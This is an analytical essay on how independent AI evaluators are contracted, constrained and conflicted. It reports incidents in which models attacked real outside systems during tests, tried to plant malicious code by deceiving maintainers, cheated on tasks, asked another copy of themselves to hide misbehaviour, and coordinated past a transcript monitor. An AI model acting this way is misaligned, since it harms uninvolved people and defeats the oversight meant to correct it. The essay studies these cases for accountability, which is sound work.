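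It would be risky to generalise from this case to incidents. METR had criticised the reasoning in a document, and Anthropic could respond by improving the document. After an incident, a developer may face litigants, regulators and angry customers who will quote the evaluator's criticism, so it has more reason to hold that criticism against the evaluator.

Timing also affects *q*. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating for the second. METR is in a similar position because OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to another METR assessment of its monitoring. If a developer fixed the terms of the next assessment before the evaluator reported on the current one, the evaluator would risk less by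 reporting an unwelcome finding.

### Who controls the text

Publication terms have changed considerably in 2026, mostly for the better. For its four-company *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. An approval rule excludes evidence by default, whereas a redaction rule includes it and requires the company to request each removal.

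For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work. METR and OpenAI then looked for wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. Losing the exact words was a real loss because they can matter a good deal in judging whether a model meant to deceive someone, though the brackets at least show readers where METR paraphrased.

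The most restrictive terms applied to the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, which Anthropic could have vetoed but left unchanged. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence that a published review provides. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, blocks the three most critical and lets the other seven be published unchanged. The reviewers behind those seven can truthfully report that the developer changed nothing, but readers will still get too favorable an impression of the developer. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but outsiders cannot rule it out when the developer holds a veto.

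In mid-October, Anthropic gave up its veto over what its embedded METR team publishes. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team could publish its conclusions about the safety of Anthropic's Claude models without the company being able to block them. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's terms are not typical, because Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biological risk nonprofit SecureBio, less access and more limited rights to publish.

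METR had set out its own conditions in *Our approach to working with AI companies* the day before Anthropic's announcement. As METR later described them, it must be free to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. The second disclosure is more valuable because it lets readers know which conclusions to treat with care. Nearly every report based on confidential material will have something removed, so readers learn little from knowing only that redactions occurred.

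OpenAI's November agreements contain similar rights, with some extra restrictions. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but will be hard to apply when a finding is both unfavourable and confidential, as most findings about a training failure would be. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

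Transluce's agreement is stricter. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If this rule had applied in August, METR could have published very little, because an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let METR publish results about that model, so an evaluator asked to help with an incident should insist on the same right.

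When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is a useful safeguard because an evaluator that softened only its public report would have to explain the difference to the committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so no one outside OpenAI settles the dispute.

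| Engagement | What the developer can do to the text | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May | Decide which non-public evidence appears | Whether redacted information was important to the conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact any non-public information; limit verbatim reasoning | Scope and terms; whether important redactions remain undescribed |
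| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto the whole review | That Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
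| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Request redactions; bar results about internal-only models | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

Unlike these rights, a fixed publication schedule would let outsiders notice when a report is missing. An evaluator with no schedule can drop an awkward topic without anyone outside knowing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disputes.

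### What Anthropic removed in November

The disclosure terms were first seriously tested on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment, as it had at OpenAI.

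METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

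Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential material could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

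Anthropic's reason is plausible. An account of which methods speed up AI research would be useful to competitors, and anyone who worries about a race between developers has a further reason to keep it private. But the same reason would justify removing almost any good evidence on this subject, as well as much of what an incident investigator needs to publish about training. Even when a developer applies such a rule in good faith, it could leave the public with very little information.

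The redactions left readers with conclusions they could not check. Anthropic had said in October that it wanted evaluators to share both evidence and reasoned conclusions, since the company could not publish everything itself. Cotra had warned in September that "we can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgment". METR's assessment required a lot of such judgement, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. If METR had leaned towards the reading Anthropic preferred, even unintentionally, outsiders could not have detected it.

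Some evidence suggests that METR did not simply adopt Anthropic's account. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could also compare the public version of the risk report with a private one. Publicly, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less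 than two".

This shows what an evaluator with access can contribute, but it is a weaker test of candour than it looks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and had called on the industry to slow down. A finding that Anthropic was accelerating therefore suited his argument. METR did publish the gap between the two versions of the risk report, which was more awkward for the company. Even so, a developer facing claims for damages after an incident would probably find an evaluator's conclusions much harder to accept.

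Disclosure did bring Anthropic unwelcome coverage, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both put the redactions in their headlines. A developer that expects such coverage has a reason to remove less next time. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it covers only the evaluator's choices. The effect depends on journalists continuing to care, and if every assessment arrives with most of its evidence missing, they will give later notices much less attention than the first.

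### Familiarity and people who change sides

A familiarity threat can arise without any bargaining over access. METR spent six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but its staff worked on the Anthropic assessment for eleven weeks, and Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Over weeks or months, evaluators learn who is overworked, who tried to fix a problem and who argued for a safer choice and lost. This makes their account fairer to the people involved, but it also makes it harder to write that those people were negligent. GovAI's continuous assessments would reveal more than short visits do, but they would increase this threat.

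Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules that accountants have to meet. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks similar rules would probably require the METR staff who deal with Anthropic to recuse themselves. Gyges may well be right, since METR itself acknowledges strong social ties. But applying accountants' rules in full would be difficult. METR lists 27 technical staff apart from its leadership, and six METR employees are already embedded at Anthropic. US law requires the partners who lead a company's audit to rotate off it after five years. A large accounting firm can do this easily, but an evaluator of METR's size would soon run out of qualified people with no friends at the company.

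METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Applying this policy to individual investigators would help. Readers would learn more from a statement that one of three investigators had a close friend on the team under investigation, and did not work on the part involving that team, than from a general statement that some staff have social ties.

People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, as did Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which explanations to distrust. But they might judge the company too harshly as easily as too leniently, since some leave unhappy with it. Tom Cunningham, an economist now on METR's staff, left OpenAI in 2025, and *Wired* reported that he had complained that the company's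 economic research was drifting towards advocacy.

Evaluators who hope to join a developer present a different risk, and credit-rating agencies offer the best comparison. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared ratings by analysts who later joined companies they had rated with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. More encouragingly, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities. This was presumably because accurate work helped them get hired.

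The prospect of a job with a developer is likely to affect AI evaluators in two ways. Developers want safety researchers who are good at finding problems, so a record of finding them should help a candidate. But there is still a temptation to go easier on the one company where the candidate hopes to work, especially since an evaluator may know only a handful of possible employers. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, during which people can't take jobs that would conflict with their previous work. A cool-off period that stops assessors from moving to a rival developer protects trade secrets, but protecting their judgement would require stopping OpenAI from hiring them soon after they report.

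### Experiments on choosing and paying auditors

The best experimental evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

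Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers' checks showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

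These effects are large, but they apply only partly to METR or Transluce. The trial simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the plants' payments. METR has already refused such payments, but Anthropic and OpenAI still chose it, and the trial gives some reason to worry about that even without a fee. However, the size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't indicate how large it would be for METR. Many of the Gujarat auditors were selling cheap paperwork that few people would ever read, whereas METR publishes its findings under its own name and would lose most of its value to donors if readers stopped believing them.

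Two features of the trial would also be hard to reproduce in AI auditing. Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, so a regulator could assign them an auditor they had not chosen. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could usually decline to take part, so pooled funding alone would not do what the Gujarat reform did. The engineers could also return to a chimney and measure it again, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's November assessment, because Anthropic holds the evidence. In the earlier calculation's terms, repeat measurements made exposure much more likely, and AI evaluation has no good substitute for them yet.

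Evidence from psychology transfers more directly to unpaid evaluators, because it concerns biases that people don't notice. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the rest that they worked for a different company that did business with it. Auditors who imagined that the company was their client were about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though nobody's income depended on the answer.

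Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people believe such biased judgements in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants valued a fictional company while acting for either its buyer or its seller. Those on the seller's side gave higher valuations, and the two sides still disagreed when the researchers asked for private estimates and paid participants for accuracy. Participants seem to have persuaded themselves, which would make the calculation in the earlier table partly irrelevant, since an evaluator can soften a finding without deciding to.

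Both studies briefly put people in imagined roles, with no colleagues to challenge them and no public audience for their findings. METR's investigators work in teams and publish their methods, which should reduce bias. But their ties to developers are real and last for months, and much of their evidence is at least as ambiguous as an accounting case. The studies support the claim that affiliation can bias unpaid evaluators, but they can't show by how much. Bias could also work against the developer. METR exists because its staff and donors think AI could cause a catastrophe, and people who believe this may be too ready to see ambiguous evidence as alarming.

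Disclosure, such as METR's footnote, has its own problems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than when they weren't told about the conflict.

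METR's situation differs, since its reputation suffers if readers catch it exaggerating or softening. But readers of the footnote, like the people guessing at the coins, know that a conflict exists and don't know how much to discount for it. METR's statements about redactions are more useful because they link specific gaps in the evidence to specific conclusions. METR could similarly list the passages where concern about its relationships changed what it wrote.

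## When evaluators investigate failures in their own work

An evaluator with no worries about money or access can still find it hard to criticise its own work. The incidents of summer 2026 produced three examples of this self-review threat. Irregular had supplied the environment in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet, the UK AI Security Institute had itself run a test that went wrong, and METR had assessed two of the models involved a few weeks earlier. Each had information that an investigation needed and a reason to prefer some explanations to others.

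### Irregular's environment and Anthropic's changing explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own tests. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, all in environments that Irregular provided. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. Anthropic's prompt told them they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company noticed the mistake until the review.

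Anthropic wrote that it conducted the review in collaboration with Irregular, but the collaboration seems to have started late. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, told Irregular on 27 July and published on 30 July. Irregular can therefore have had little influence over what Anthropic found, and any influence it had was probably on how Anthropic explained the findings.

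The two companies' interests partly conflicted over how to explain the failure. Irregular would look careless if the environment was to blame, and Anthropic's product would look dangerous if the model was. Opposite biases can keep two parties honest, but both companies also wanted to go on working together, and neither would object to calling the failure "a misunderstanding between us". Anthropic added that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, the engineering practice of studying a failure without looking for someone to punish. That practice encourages people to talk, but it leaves Irregular's other customers not knowing whether the error was in Irregular's usual set-up or in one client's instructions.

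The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since they all involved the same vendor, Irregular. The company told reporters for Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that its investigation was continuing. Irregular is the right company to establish how its machines were configured and who had agreed to what, but someone else should decide whether it should have caught the mistake.

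Anthropic's account of the causes changed twice in six weeks:

| Date | Anthropic incidents known | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Three | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment |
| 31 August | Three | A failure of operational security, plus two alignment problems |
| 9 September | Four | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, in environments that should have been sealed |

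In July, Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. The evidence was mainly that the models had written this in their reasoning. Anthropic's researchers then tested this explanation on Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried them most. They restarted it from points partway through the incident, changed the evidence so that the internet looked more obviously real, and let it continue. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of output from the incident, without what had come before. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time.

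Anthropic concluded in September that the model had been reading the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic thus replaced an explanation that largely excused its model with one that didn't. It had named both alignment problems by 31 August, before it announced a signed agreement with any outside investigator. This is decent evidence that a developer can correct its own first account. However, Anthropic had said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, so its researchers knew that outsiders would probably check their work.

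The prospect of METR's review also improved the inquiry before METR started work, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of records for an outsider. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. Anthropic had used AI agents for that search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Comparing Anthropic's list of runs with Irregular's might have exposed the gap sooner.

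Meanwhile, Anthropic had written new rules and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), asked every organisation testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them. By default, cyber tests should have no internet access. Testers should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor each run as it happens. The rules are sensible, and Anthropic follows them internally, but they rest on its own diagnosis of what went wrong. They also give a company some say over whether its evaluators' laboratories are good enough to examine its models. Findings from an outside investigation of the Irregular incidents would give the rules a firmer basis.

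### METR's agreement with Anthropic

That finding is supposed to come from METR, which agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. In July, Anthropic had also said the access under discussion included running the relevant models. These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI.

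The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Formally, though, Anthropic could refuse an extension.

METR does not appear to have reported yet. Eight weeks from 9 September was early November, and on 23 November METR's list of updates had nothing on the Anthropic incidents. The list also omits the August investigation at OpenAI, so it isn't conclusive. METR warned in July that a thorough inquiry could take months, so a delay would not in itself be a bad sign. Until METR publishes, everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic and, to a much smaller extent, Irregular.

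### AISI and the test it ran itself

Unlike Anthropic, whose case involved a contractor, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed and ran its test itself, then investigated what had happened. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers, one of whom spotted the problem and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

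To measure the most the models could do, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the models had not escaped from anything. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute shut everything down within about an hour.

AISI acknowledged several of its own mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and there was no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

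Other parts of AISI's account are more favourable to itself. AISI described the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, and said it had surfaced it "in a controlled evaluation". But the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, and it was not controlled in the respect that mattered. AISI learned something important by accident, and was alerted by general security monitoring rather than by the test. This doesn't make the account dishonest, and most organisations would describe such an accident the same way, but an outside investigator would have had less reason to do so.

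People outside AISI disagreed about how serious the lapse was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI shared a failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science and reasonable practice, though he too had reservations about the monitoring. Apollo does similar work, so he understands the trade-offs better than most people, but he also has an interest in a lenient standard.

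In October, AISI followed up with a much more detailed study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a long task outgrows a model's working memory, the model writes notes to itself. The researchers took Mythos 5's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the target.

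With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it attacked in every trial, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 trials. Other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would hurt real people, but the gap between what the model said and what it did was especially large in Mythos 5.

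These results make it harder to blame the incident on AISI's set-up alone, which is convenient for AISI. There is still good reason to believe them, because Anthropic had found much the same pattern in its own incident, and it would have preferred a different answer. Anthropic also published an analysis of the AISI incident on the same day as AISI. Each organisation described the other's work as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues also write that they worked closely with Anthropic and discussed findings throughout. The two October studies are therefore weaker evidence than two separate studies would be.

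AISI's choice of what to study in depth is more concerning than the results. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that secure test environments are essential, but limit their paper to the alignment of the models. They ran careful experiments on why Mythos 5 acted as it did, but the paper has no comparable analysis of AISI's decision to leave internet access open without live monitoring. An outsider equally interested in both might have rerun the original exercise with a working prompt and explicit limits, and counted how many of the 19 actions recurred. They could also have asked who was responsible for reviewing the risk and why that review had not been done.

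UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI separately tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with support from the NCSC. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. AISI therefore decided for itself, with help from another part of the same government, when it was safe to start again.

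METR is due to review this incident too. In August, AISI was still discussing the scope with METR, and by the autumn it was sharing transcripts and access. The same METR list contains no report on this incident. METR is better placed than AISI to judge AISI's decisions, but it also has a conflict because it lists AISI as a supporter. The conflict may be mild, because METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August and could probably manage without AISI's support. METR ought to state the amount of that support when it publishes, so that readers can judge the conflict.

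### What METR had already assessed

METR also has its own earlier work to consider, because it published assessments of both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An evaluator is not necessarily at fault for what a model it assessed does later, so the important questions are what METR examined and what it concluded.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5 narrowly, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, mainly to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. It failed to find one because the tasks weren't hard enough. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It called the evaluation preliminary and noted that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The events of July don't contradict any of these findings. METR had not examined whether Mythos 5 would attack outsiders to finish an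 exercise, and had not claimed to. Anthropic had much more opportunity to find out, and has acknowledged that its own pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

In its GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, METR (2026) again concentrated on capabilities, because it thought these mattered more than alignment in limiting the risk of catastrophe from current models. But it also had to address the model's behaviour, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The cheating made it almost impossible to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.

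OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR called the detection and reporting of such problems "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could see these tendencies, it would probably see worse ones, because OpenAI avoided training models on their written reasoning, monitored its internal use of them extensively, and shared incidents with METR.

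METR published this on 26 June, the day before OpenAI's on-call staff, responding to an alert about the ExploitGym agents, advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's monitoring had picked up the signs, as METR expected, but nobody acted on them in time. Even without hindsight, METR's reasoning had a weakness, because the incidents a company has caught show that it can catch some but not how many it has missed.

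METR warned that confirming whether models were learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems, and that nobody should treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. A fair investigator would give METR credit for these serious caveats, but would also want to know whether the incidents OpenAI shared in June included the message boards its staff had seen in May. If they did, METR had offered reassurance despite a clear warning sign. If they didn't, OpenAI had been less open than METR believed, and one of METR's three grounds for reassurance was weaker than it looked.

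The August investigation could not answer this, because its remit excluded OpenAI's response process and began on 26 June, the day METR's assessment came out. OpenAI chose that date for a different reason, and nothing suggests that METR wanted the restriction. But the restriction spared both METR and OpenAI an uncomfortable question.

METR did other work for Anthropic that bears more directly on the incidents than its June assessment of Mythos 5. In March, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had been involved in the January incident, which nobody had noticed yet. Later that month, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic has since admitted that its work on monitoring overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations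 above all". METR's tester may have had no chance to see this gap, since the exercise covered only some of Anthropic's systems. An investigator should still ask whether the tester could have found it, and METR is badly placed to ask that about its own work.

New assessments have continued to appear alongside the investigation. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (METR, 2026) and recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September (METR, 2026), two weeks after Anthropic announced the investigation. In both cases METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's written case about misalignment, and METR's head was one of the reviewers. A harsh incident report would not necessarily contradict the pre-release evaluations, because they dealt with AI research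 abilities, but it could easily contradict a favourable view of Anthropic's case on misalignment.

The most serious self-review problem may concern METR's priorities more than any individual assessment. In 2023, METR promoted responsible scaling policies, under which developers tie their safeguards to what their models can do. Its June assessments also emphasised capability. If the investigation found that evaluators should have spent more of the spring testing what models tend to do, METR would be criticising an approach it had helped establish. It would also have to base that criticism on evidence that could reasonably be read either way.

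### The Building Research Establishment before Grenfell

Britain's building industry shows what can happen when one organisation tests products, helps to set the standard and investigates the failures. In June 2017, fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised, among other organisations, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997.

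Manufacturers paid BRE to test how their cladding and insulation behaved in a fire. BRE had also helped develop the large-scale test for external walls and the criteria for passing it. For many years, the government also paid BRE to investigate real fires and advise on what they meant for the building rules.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found serious failings in BRE's testing, including poor practices, a lack of scientific rigour and, in some cases, a desire to keep customers happy at the expense of public safety. In 2014, the manufacturer Celotex passed a test of insulation later used on Grenfell by placing fire-resisting boards at critical points in the test wall. The Inquiry concluded that BRE was complicit in this. BRE's test report did not mention the boards.

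BRE's fire investigations are the closer parallel to incident response in AI. The Inquiry examined BRE's reports to government on fires at Knowsley Heights in 1991, Garnock Court in 1999 and The Edge in 2005. It found that all three were far from comprehensive because they failed to identify or assess important contributing factors, and that they left officials with the false impression that the regulations and guidance were working. A BRE investigator who reported problems with either would have cast doubt on a system of guidance and testing in which BRE had a large part.

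The Inquiry's findings don't show that self-review caused these omissions. BRE also faced commercial pressure, and some of its work was simply poor. Even a candid investigator achieves little if the client can withhold the findings. In 2001, BRE ran tests for the government on panels of the type later used on Grenfell, and they burned violently. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance.

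Unlike BRE, METR receives no fees from developers, publishes much of its work, and disclosed the limits of its June assessments at the time. Nobody has accused it of helping a developer rig a test. But the two organizations have a similar range of roles. BRE supplied much of the evidence that the system worked, and then much of the explanation when it failed, so for decades few outsiders could notice that the evidence and the explanation were both wrong. AI evaluation is only a few years old, but it depends on a similarly small group of experts.

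### Giving evidence and judging it

The obvious reply is that the people who ran a test know best how it failed. AISI's staff understood their exercise well enough to stop it within an hour of the alert and later rebuild it for experiments. Irregular knows things about its environments that METR would take weeks to learn. METR's June team remembers what OpenAI told it and what the team asked for and didn't get. Excluding these people would make an investigation slower and probably less accurate.

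But the reply is a reason to use them as witnesses, who need not also judge what happened. Irregular can hand over configuration files, network logs and its correspondence with Anthropic, and can explain what they mean. AISI can describe how it decided to allow internet access. Each can put forward a signed theory of what went wrong. Somebody else should then decide whether the evidence supports these theories, what a competent evaluator would have done, and how to divide the blame between the test and the model.

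The division is less clear in practice, because choosing which evidence to hand over already requires judgement. Anthropic's July search accidentally missed a whole set of runs. So whoever judges the evidence must be able to see how the witness selected it, ask for more, and check a sample against the original records, as METR did with the message board at OpenAI. They also need enough technical skill to notice when an expert witness leaves something out, because a judge who relies on Irregular to explain every log will tend to accept Irregular's account.

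METR could start the separation with its own staff. Those who worked on the June and March assessments would give the investigators their notes, their questions to the companies and the answers, but would not help draft the findings. This would deal with personal embarrassment, but all METR staff would still share an interest in its reputation, so someone outside METR should write any finding on whether METR missed something it should have caught in its earlier assessments. AISI would be a poor choice this year, despite being well suited on technical grounds, because METR is reviewing AISI's incident, and two organisations that are judging each other at the same time both have a reason to be gentle.

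## When the adviser on a fix also certifies it

When an evaluator explains an incident well, the developer will probably ask it how to prevent another one. Refusing would seem unreasonable, since the evaluator has just spent weeks learning where the weak points are. But giving that advice creates a conflict if the same evaluator later rates the repair.

Auditors have been in this position before, notably at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for other work. The board committee that investigated the collapse found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of transactions, known as LJM and Chewco, which helped Enron keep losses and debts out of the accounts that Andersen then audited. Congress responded to this and other scandals in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley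 Act, which restricts the other services an auditor can provide to a company it audits.

### From diagnosis to approval

Suppose agents at an AI developer coordinate an attack through an improvised message board. The developer's monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, misses the attack. An evaluator who helps afterwards could take any of the steps below. The last column shows roughly how US rules would treat a financial auditor who did the equivalent with a company's accounting controls.

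| Step | What the evaluator does | Could a financial auditor do the equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Shows that the monitor reads each transcript separately, so it can't see coordination | Yes |
| Recommend | Proposes that the monitor compare agents' messages | Yes, if management decides whether to do it |
| Design | Writes the monitor's instructions and sets the threshold for an alert | No |
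| Operate | Reviews the alerts every day | No |
| Approve | Decides that the developer may resume the run | No |
| Certify | Tells the public that the new monitoring works | Yes, if it did not design, operate or approve the monitoring |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, explained why auditors may recommend changes to a company's controls but not design them in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, issued in January 2003. The SEC started from the principles that auditors can't act as management, audit their own work or advocate for their clients. It reasoned that auditors have to understand a company's controls to do an audit, so they will notice weaknesses and ought to mention them, but that designing a control involves making decisions for the company. An auditor may even give a contractor recommendations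 on a new inventory system, as long as the contractor designs it.

Auditors of larger US companies must also give an opinion on the companies' financial controls. An auditor can therefore recommend a control one year and judge it the next. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when it suggests a monitor and later rates it.

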